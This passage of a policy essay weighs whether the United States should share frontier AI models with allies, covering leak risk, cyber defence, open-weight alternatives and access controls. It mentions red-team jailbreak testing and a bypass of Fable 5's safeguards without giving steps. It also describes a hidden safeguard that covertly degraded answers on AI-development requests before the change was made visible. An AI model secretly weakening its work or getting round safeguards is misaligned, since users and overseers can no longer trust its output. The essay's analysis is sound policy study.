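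The case for giving an ally the model is also weaker when both countries run the same software. If American engineers repair wolfSSL, Belgium gets the repair without using Mythos. If Belgium is refused the model, it mainly loses help with software that nobody else runs, such as its tax system or hospital records, which American companies have little reason to search. A cyberattack in November forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it.

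An attack on software used mainly in one country can also hurt outsiders. In 2017 Russian military hackers tampered with updates to an accounting program that few people outside Ukraine had heard of. The malware they delivered this way, NotPetya, spread to the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drugmaker Merck, among many others, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. An American official who refuses to help an ally with its own obscure software therefore puts American companies at some risk too.

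### What British testers add

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit Britain's AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Raconteur describes tests in which 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models succeeded at least once against every model and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, about one for every 29 attempts.

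The developers did not already know about at least some of these flaws. In 2025 Anthropic said that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on almost any forbidden request, and that the company had restructured its safeguards as a result. It is harder to show that British testers find things their American counterparts would miss. The two agencies have worked together on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes, and it is seldom clear from public accounts which agency found what.

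A second team should still help, because no team finds everything. If each independently found 60% of the flaws in a model, one team would miss 40% and two would miss 16%. The benefit is smaller if both teams use the same methods.

The institute also advises a government that has no frontier developer of its own to protect. On 29 November its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that the prospect of AI building its successors without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They thought, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also said there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal,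 *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). Burnham took the warning to a parliamentary committee the next day and said he wanted a G20 agreement on AI in 2027.

An American official who fears self-improvement should want more warnings like this from people who have tested the models. But the institute can't compel companies to give it access, and in the autumn it went 17 days without new American models.

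British politicians have already encountered something like the self-improvement argument. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White, who heads its British and Irish business, repeated the company's original reason for the redactions, that the material could speed up other developers (White 2026). She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

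This refusal came from a company, which withheld a report rather than a model. But the reasoning is the same and has the same problem, because a committee of MPs trains no models and could speed up a rival only through a leak. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for the report in confidence by 11 December. If he doesn't get it, an allied parliament will have to trust the best evidence for premise 1 without seeing it.

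### Medicine, trade and influence

Benefits to science and public services are harder to add up, but a study in Kenya measured one of them. In 2025 Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to compare clinicians with and without an AI assistant over 39,849 patient visits. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and flagged possible mistakes during the visit. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The share of patients who said they still felt unwell afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the effect on health is less certain than the effect on errors.

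Patients in Nairobi received this benefit, and Kenya has no laboratory that could use the access to build a rival frontier model. Refusing access there would have denied patients the benefit while protecting almost nothing.

Trade benefits the United States directly. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government supports the ones it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The order is meant to spread American technology and standards and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Eleven months later, the department barred foreigners from using two of the best American models.

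Supporters of exports claim that adoption abroad strengthens the country that provides the technology. One way is through revenue, if it pays for more chips than are needed to serve the foreign customers. If foreign sales left the leader with 5% more research compute on balance, the leader would gain about 0.7 months of ordinary progress a year, by the formula used earlier for research speed. The sales would have to add about 15% to the leader's research compute to offset the 2.2 months that a rival gained from shared access in the worked example.

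Wider access also gives Washington influence. A government whose ministries run on American models has a reason to cooperate with Washington on chip controls or AI safety rules. Some of that influence comes from Washington's ability to cut the models off, but each time it does, its customers learn to depend on it less. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that allies won't adopt American AI and forgo China's if they expect the US government to keep restricting access without warning.

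### Eighteen days in June

The June order left Fable 5 unavailable to the public for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The shutdown interrupted the work of American users as well as foreign ones. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June.

Security teams complained most loudly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the administration, saying it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She added that security companies employ engineers of many nationalities. A rule that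 lets only half a team use a tool slows down the other half, and she expected some of them to find workarounds that nobody could monitor.

The direct damage was probably modest. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to rely on it. If the shutdown stopped all of Glasswing's searching, it delayed the discovery of roughly 20,000 flaws, based on the average rate for April to July. But partners already had more findings than they could handle, and could spend the time fixing those. No attack is publicly known to have succeeded because of the interruption.

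The damage to trust may last longer. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly told G7 leaders that the ban underscored the dangers of relying on American models. The European Commission told Axios that it could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it negotiated for Mythos. That reduced the immediate harm but left the Commission dependent on another American company. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere said governments had decided to work with American products where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative, so it stands to gain if people believe this.

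### Whether refused states turn to China or build their own

Announcements of national AI programmes are easy to find. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, lists a British coalition that includes BAE Systems and promises the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". It also lists a package of European Commission proposals for home-grown AI tools and computing infrastructure. Plans like these take months to prepare, so the June order can hardly have prompted them. RUSI argues that such orders will strengthen an existing push for independence.

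Actual spending has been smaller and also began earlier. Britain had already spent about £225 million on Isambard-AI, and in September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML put €1.3 billion into Mistral. These are large sums for European AI, but the leading American developers raise tens of billions of dollars.

Several countries and regions have also produced models:

- The United Arab Emirates trained its own Falcon models, beginning in 2023.
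- Singapore's national programme now builds on Qwen, the open-weight family from China's Alibaba.
- UlizaLlama, made for speakers of African languages, adapts Meta's Llama.
- Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American project, in February 2026.

None of these is close to the frontier, and all predate the June order. Most were meant to handle local languages that American companies served badly, not to replace a model that had been refused. So there is little evidence so far that refusal creates frontier developers. But six months is too short to judge, since a large data centre takes years to plan and build.

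Turning to open-weight models is much easier. RUSI describes Qwen as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and reports that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Here too, refusal is only part of the reason for the models' popularity. Open models are free to download and easy to adapt, and many of these users would have chosen them even without US restrictions.

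An ally that switches to Kimi gets a research assistant only about three months behind the best public one. The United States then loses a customer and prevents very little AI research. Moonshot earns nothing from a free download, but China gains some influence over which tools and standards the ally's engineers learn.

The most serious case is refusing an ally that has the chips and staff to build a strong model of its own. As a customer, it has little reason to spend billions on one, but it has much more reason if its access can stop suddenly, as happened on the afternoon of Friday 12 June. If it succeeds and publishes the weights, as Mistral often does, Chinese laboratories can download them. A refusal meant to prevent a leak to China would then have helped cause something worse than a leak of remote access, because nobody can switch off a published model. It would also have made any slowdown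 harder to agree on.

Suppose a leak through the ally and a published model would each give the rival the same 2.2 months. If the ally has a 5% chance of leaking, refusing the ally backfires if it adds more than 5 percentage points to the chance that such a model is published. Estonia could not build the model, so its risk is close to zero. For France or the United Arab Emirates the risk is real but limited, because the new model would have to be better than Kimi to add anything to what China already has.

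### The British bomb

The United States once stopped sharing nuclear weapons technology with an ally, which then built the weapons itself. British physicists worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, and in 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that full cooperation would continue after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended that cooperation by banning the transfer of nuclear weapons secrets to any other country. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The following year Congress amended the law, the two governments signed an agreement to share designs, and Britain began making warheads based on American ones.

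The Act delayed Britain without stopping it, and Britain spent scarce money working out what the United States already knew. The United States resumed cooperation after Britain had proved it could manage alone and the Soviet launch of Sputnik had made allies seem more valuable. A government refused AI today could conclude that the way to regain access is to become a developer.

The Act probably did not cause the British programme, though. Before the law passed, Britain had already decided to set up a nuclear research centre and build a reactor to make plutonium. Margaret Gowing, the programme's official historian, traced the bomb to an almost instinctive feeling that a great power must have such a weapon. American help might have made the British bomb quicker and cheaper to build without leading Britain to give it up.

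Supporters of restriction can also cite Klaus Fuchs as a case of secrets leaking through an ally to the main rival. He came to the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos with the British team and gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. But Fuchs had passed on the design by the end of the war, so the 1946 American law restricting nuclear sharing came too late to stop him, and at least two Americans at Los Alamos were also spying for Moscow.

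AI differs from the bomb in ways that make Britain's path of building its own less attractive. A bomb from 1952 could still destroy a city ten years later, but a two-year-old model is of limited use against attackers with new ones, so an ally would have to keep paying to stay near the frontier. Britain also had nobody else to get a bomb from, while a refused state today can download an open model such as Kimi in an afternoon. And Britain had its own access to uranium, whereas almost any ally that trains a large model will use American-designed chips, which Washington can also restrict. Most refused allies will therefore probably make do with open models. Those that do try to build their own will usually have no equivalent of the people Britain had in 1946 who had already helped to build the American bomb.

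### Whether older models would do

Those who favour restriction can reply that an ally loses little by waiting, because many benefits come from models no longer at the frontier and the rest arrive a few months late. This is plainly right for the clinics in Nairobi, where GPT-4o reduced errors even though it was far weaker than the models in dispute in 2026. The same is true of translation and most office work.

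Access to older models is not enough for safety testing, because examining last year's model reveals little about the flaws in this year's. Testers can examine the new model after its release, but by then the public is using it.

Cyber defence is the most difficult case, because an organisation that gets a model like Mythos late has less time to fix security holes before attackers can find them. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Burnham said there were more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

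How much this matters depends on how fast the organisation fixes flaws. Suppose its software contains 600 serious flaws and attackers get a comparable model nine months after the first defenders do. The table shows how many flaws are still open when the attackers get their model.

| Flaws fixed per month | Access from the start | Access three months late |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 300 |
| 75 | 0 | 150 |
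| 100 | 0 | 0 |

A three-month delay doubles the number of holes for the slowest organisation, while the fastest finishes in time with or without the delay. These numbers are invented, but public bodies with old software and few engineers are probably closer to the slowest organisation.

An older model could make up for some of the delay. If it found 150 of the 600 flaws, the slowest organisation would have enough to fix during the three-month wait and would lose nothing by the end, as long as the newer model found the rest. Garrity's figures support this version of the reply, because people who can't keep up with known flaws don't urgently need a model that finds more. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos is any better than other models at finding vulnerabilities (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

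The evidence is against Schneier on this. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos as with an older model, and Britain's institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so its results could exaggerate the gap between the models. If the older model did find only a tenth of the flaws, the slowest organisation would run out of work after five weeks and end with 240 unfixed flaws instead of 150, which means the older model would have undone 40% of the harm from the delay.

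Anthropic concedes that public models already find many vulnerabilities, but not the most sophisticated ones. An attacker with a newer model needs to find only one sophisticated flaw that the defender's older model missed.

Many allies could tolerate a single three-month delay, particularly if they had a good public model in the meantime. But the self-improvement argument applies to every new model, and more strongly as models get better at research, so an ally refused access for that reason would start late each time.

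## Sharing a model while limiting its use for AI research

A provider can share a model but try to keep people from using it for AI research. This gives an official who worries about self-improvement an option between refusing the model and handing it over without conditions. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and had to change its method within two days.

### The hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5

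Fable 5, released on 9 June, was the first Mythos-class model available to the public. Anthropic's launch announcement listed filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a filter caught a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. A fourth safeguard appeared only on page 13 of the system card, the 319-page safety document released with the model. It covered "frontier LLM development", such as building systems to train large language models or designing AI chips.

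*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Under that wording, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful, without any sign to the user, by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or slightly retraining it. The system card expressly ruled out switching to a weaker model, which is how Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the original safeguard. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

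The stated reason was close to the self-improvement argument. Recent models could speed up their own development, and Anthropic feared helping other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It was unsure how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a filter would also hinder developers who ignored the terms. In the same document, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing its senior researchers, so it was acting on the modest version of premise 1. But it restricted all users, so an American start-up got the same weakened answers as a foreign laboratory.

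Researchers objected within hours, partly because hidden changes can distort research. Suppose a scientist asks Fable 5 to program two training methods and compares the results. If the safeguard weakens the code for one of them, the scientist may discard the better method without learning why it failed. Hidden changes would also distort measurements of how well Fable 5 does AI research. Safety researchers use much of the same training code as other developers, and the essay on silent safeguards reports that almost none of the safety researchers its writer spoke to could tell whether the safeguard would affect them. Users also couldn't report mistakes they couldn't see, although such complaints had helped Anthropic improve earlier filters.

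Critics also thought the rule favoured Anthropic, which could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. In response, Howard proposed restricting the leader instead. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz considered the restriction legitimate even if Anthropic's motives were partly commercial, but called hiding it a serious mistake.

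Mowshowitz is right to separate the two complaints. Making the safeguard visible removes most of the distortion, because researchers know which answers to set aside, but it doesn't reduce Anthropic's advantage. A commercial motive doesn't rule out a real risk, but it is a reason for someone outside the company to check how broadly the filter applies.

Anthropic kept the safeguard hidden because a visible refusal shows people trying to get round a filter whether an attempt has worked. A visible filter therefore has to be robust, which takes time to build. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives. It now considered this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

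On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and make this visible to users. Developers who used Fable 5 through their own software would get a refusal with a reason. The company warned that the change might cause more false positives. Willison welcomed it but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

### What the safeguard covers now

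According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the filter on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 covered a narrow set of tasks as of September 2026, such as systems that spread training over many machines, the design of AI chips, and kernels (the low-level programs that carry out a chip's calculations) for certain non-standard chips. When the filter is triggered, the user sees a notice and an Opus model answers instead. Fable 5.2, released in November, presumably has a similar filter.

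Opus 5.5 also has a filter for AI development. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that flagged requests go to Opus 5, which has no such filter. A foreign laboratory therefore still gets help from a good model, and loses only the extra help that Opus 5.5 would have given.

The rule about kernels may be the most useful part. In June an Anthropic spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards were meant to protect the edge that the United States "and its allies" had in chips and the software that runs them. If better kernels got 20% more work out of a rival's existing chips, its research would go about 12% faster by the earlier formula for research speed, the same gain that the shared research assistant gave the rival in the worked example. A filter can also detect the name or instruction set of a particular chip without determining why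 somebody wants the code.

### Why most filters have to judge purpose

Most AI research consists of programming and data analysis that people also do for other reasons. Code that divides a calculation among a thousand chips might train a language model or forecast the weather. A filter can check the request and the files the model reads, but not what the user will do with the answer.

Filters work better when they have a specific target. After the June export order, Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 that blocked the reported method of bypassing its safeguards in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). AI research involves no single technique that a filter could detect in this way.

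Even an accurate filter mostly catches innocent people if what it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is frontier AI research, and that the filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests:

1. There are 1,000 frontier research requests, and the filter catches 900.
2. There are 999,000 other requests, and it flags 9,990 of them.
3. It flags 10,890 in total, of which about 92% are innocent.

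The filter could wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of ordinary requests if only half of all flagged requests were to be innocent. Anthropic's hidden safeguard was to affect even fewer requests, only 0.03% of all traffic. But if 1 request in 1,000 were frontier research, a filter that flagged so few could catch at most 30% of it.

A false flag usually does the user little harm. One commenter on the essay about silent safeguards got an answer from Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good, and the commenter would not have noticed the change of model without the notice. The harm is greater when a filter covers somebody's whole job. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research because its biology filter blocked so much. A university group that builds training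 systems may find Fable equally frustrating. Anthropic also charges for requests that the AI-development filter blocks before any answer appears, to discourage coordinated attempts to defeat the filter.

A narrow filter still lets through much useful research help. In the worked example, the shared model raised the rival's research labour from 3 times to 4 times what its staff could do alone. Suppose a filter keeps the model out of a fifth of the work, so the multiple stays at 3 for that fifth and rises to 4 for the rest. The overall multiple is then 3.75, and a year of access narrows the gap by about 1.7 months instead of 2.2, so the filter removes only about a quarter of the effect.

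### Identity checks

The provider can learn more by finding out who the customer is. The same filter, with the same error rates, performs very differently for different customers:

| Customer | Frontier research requests | Flags per million requests | Share of flags that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry with no laboratory | 1 in 100,000 | About 10,000 | 99.9% |
| All customers together | 1 in 1,000 | About 10,900 | 92% |
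| An AI laboratory | 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 9% |

These rates are invented, but if real rates are similar, the provider should probably apply the filter mainly to customers who could train a frontier model. For a ministry with no links to a laboratory, a research filter would produce thousands of false positives and catch almost nothing. Anthropic already uses "account trust signals" to reduce false positives on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

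Anthropic also relaxes some filters for customers it has vetted. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic gives approved organisations the Mythos version, which has looser biology or cybersecurity safeguards. It expanded these access programmes in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its help pages list no such programme for AI development, so a safety researcher whose work keeps triggering the filter has no obvious way to apply for an exemption.

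Identity checks would make it harder to run the thousands of fake accounts that Chinese laboratories used for distillation, but they would not stop a genuine customer from lending its account. A finance ministry can easily prove its identity, and the provider mainly needs to know who else will use the access. The provider could require named users and approved devices, though this would add some paperwork and reduce privacy. Small organisations without lawyers or compliance staff would find this hardest.

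An ally may not need the general model. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, searches a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for people to review. A ministry could use it to find vulnerabilities in its tax software without getting a general research assistant. The product is less flexible than the model, so a cyber agency investigating an unusual attack would still want the model itself.

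### Caps on use and remote access

A usage cap limits how many research agents a borrowed account can run. Suppose each of a ministry's 2,000 officials needs 50 requests a day, while one research agent sends 5,000. A daily cap of 100,000 requests for the whole ministry would support at most 20 agents, and only if no official used the model. If the cap is instead 50 requests per official, running a single agent would take 100 officials' accounts.

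Caps are less effective against distillation. Anthropic's February count for DeepSeek was only 150,000 exchanges, which this ministry could send in a day and a half. A cap also does little to stop one skilled researcher from asking a few good questions, a weakness that matters more as models get better at choosing experiments. Most office workers would never notice the limit, but it would seriously hinder a cyber team that has to search millions of lines of code. The provider could give that team a larger allowance for the search and reduce it afterwards.

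Filters and caps work only with remote access, since a recipient that holds the weights can ignore both. Remote access by itself doesn't stop research use, but the provider can revoke access later.

The drawback for honest users is that they depend on somebody else's decision, as customers discovered during the 18 days in June. Washington could reduce this problem by promising, say, 90 days' notice before it cuts off an ally's ordinary services, with an exception for a proven leak. The exception could apply to the leaking account first, so that a hospital doesn't lose its model because of something a research institute did.

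### Releasing models to foreign users later

Because open-weight models catch up so quickly, even a short delay in sharing a model removes much of what a rival could gain from it. Suppose open-weight models match each new American model after three months, and the rival's gain is proportional to the shared model's remaining lead over them. If foreign users get every model one month late, the rival in the worked example narrows the gap by about 1.5 months over the year instead of 2.2, and if they get every model three months late, the rival gains nothing.

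An ally that avoids Chinese models would still benefit from a model shared after a three-month delay, because the best American open-weight model is about six months behind the frontier. The delay therefore reduces the benefit to the rival more than the benefit to this ally. But a restricted model such as Mythos may keep its lead longer than a public one, in which case the delay would also have to be longer.

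A delay for foreign users also fails against a rival that uses American accounts. The delay does the most harm in cyber defence, where late access leaves defenders less time to fix flaws. Anthropic dealt with this in the spring by giving selected defenders Mythos Preview about two months before the public got Fable 5. Washington could similarly give allied cyber agencies a new model at once and make other foreign users wait, since most can manage with an older one.

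### Agreements between governments

An allied government could make commitments that a company's terms of service can't secure on their own. It could agree that its agencies won't use a restricted model to develop frontier AI or let anyone else use the model, and that it will keep records and punish officials who break the rules. In return, the United States could promise stable access. American arms sales already include some similar conditions: buyers need U.S. consent before transferring weapons to anyone else, and American officials can check where the weapons are.

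Inspectors can't count the ideas a laboratory got from a model the way they can count missiles. An agreement is therefore good at preventing the ally's government from deciding to lend out its access, but much weaker against spies or careless staff. It could still be worth having with a close ally. If an agreement cut the chance of a leak through Estonia from 5% to 2%, the expected loss in the worked example would fall from about three days to a little over one.

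The records also raise privacy problems. For example, the law may bar a tax agency from showing a foreign company what it asked the model about a taxpayer. The ally could keep the records itself and let a joint team inspect them after an alarm. This would protect privacy, but it would also give a dishonest agency time to delete records.

In 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations for managing automated AI research. It recommends that countries with national AI institutes write guidelines together and develop technical ways to verify how others use AI. It also proposes an American consortium to test this technology on real hardware and build a fully verifiable data centre. These are still proposals, so for now an agreement with an ally would probably rest mostly on trust, records and the threat of losing access.

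### Limiting chips instead of models

Limiting compute avoids the need to judge a request's purpose, because a laboratory needs many chips to train a frontier model whatever it tells the provider about its plans. Seven of IFP's recommendations aim to extend the American lead. They cover chipmaking equipment, chips, distillation, the theft of weights, electricity and data centres, and none would refuse models to allies.

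In the formula for research speed, the shared model made the rival 12% faster. Cutting the rival's research compute by about 17% would cancel this gain. Washington could therefore share a model with a country that has a laboratory while limiting how many extra chips it sells there, or requiring operators to report which customers use large clusters. The ministries could then use the assistant without the laboratory's research speeding up.

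A fixed limit on chips becomes weaker over time. If methods improve fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, after two years one chip can do work that would have taken 16 at the start. Officials would have to lower the limit regularly or accept that it only delays the laboratory. The limit also does nothing about chips the country already has, unless its government agrees to inspections.

The burden of a chip limit depends on what else the country wants to do with its chips. A ministry that uses Claude remotely needs no chips of its own, so the limit doesn't affect it. But a drug company or weather service may need a large cluster, and an ally that hopes to build an AI industry would probably resent a chip limit more than a filter on Claude. Reporting requirements would annoy these users less than a limit, but they would reveal some commercial plans.

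### Governments with and without an AI laboratory

For a government like Estonia's, giving only named officials remote access, and having the government promise not to share that access, would remove most of the risk. A generous cap on usage would limit the damage if somebody broke the promise. The provider could leave out the filter for AI research, since nearly everything it caught would be innocent. Delaying access would weaken Estonia's cyber defences while preventing very little AI research.

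A government that has a laboratory needs different terms for different users. French ministries could have the same access as Estonian ones if the provider watches for sudden changes in volume. Mistral could keep buying public models with the filter on. If Washington ever let Mistral use a restricted model for research, it could ask the company not to publish the weights of models built with this help, so that Chinese laboratories can't download them.

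Separating ministries from laboratories is less convincing in the United Arab Emirates, where the main AI group has close ties to the state. Limits on chips would be more effective there, and easier to check than promises about models, because American companies are due to run much of the Abu Dhabi campus and could see who is using the machines.
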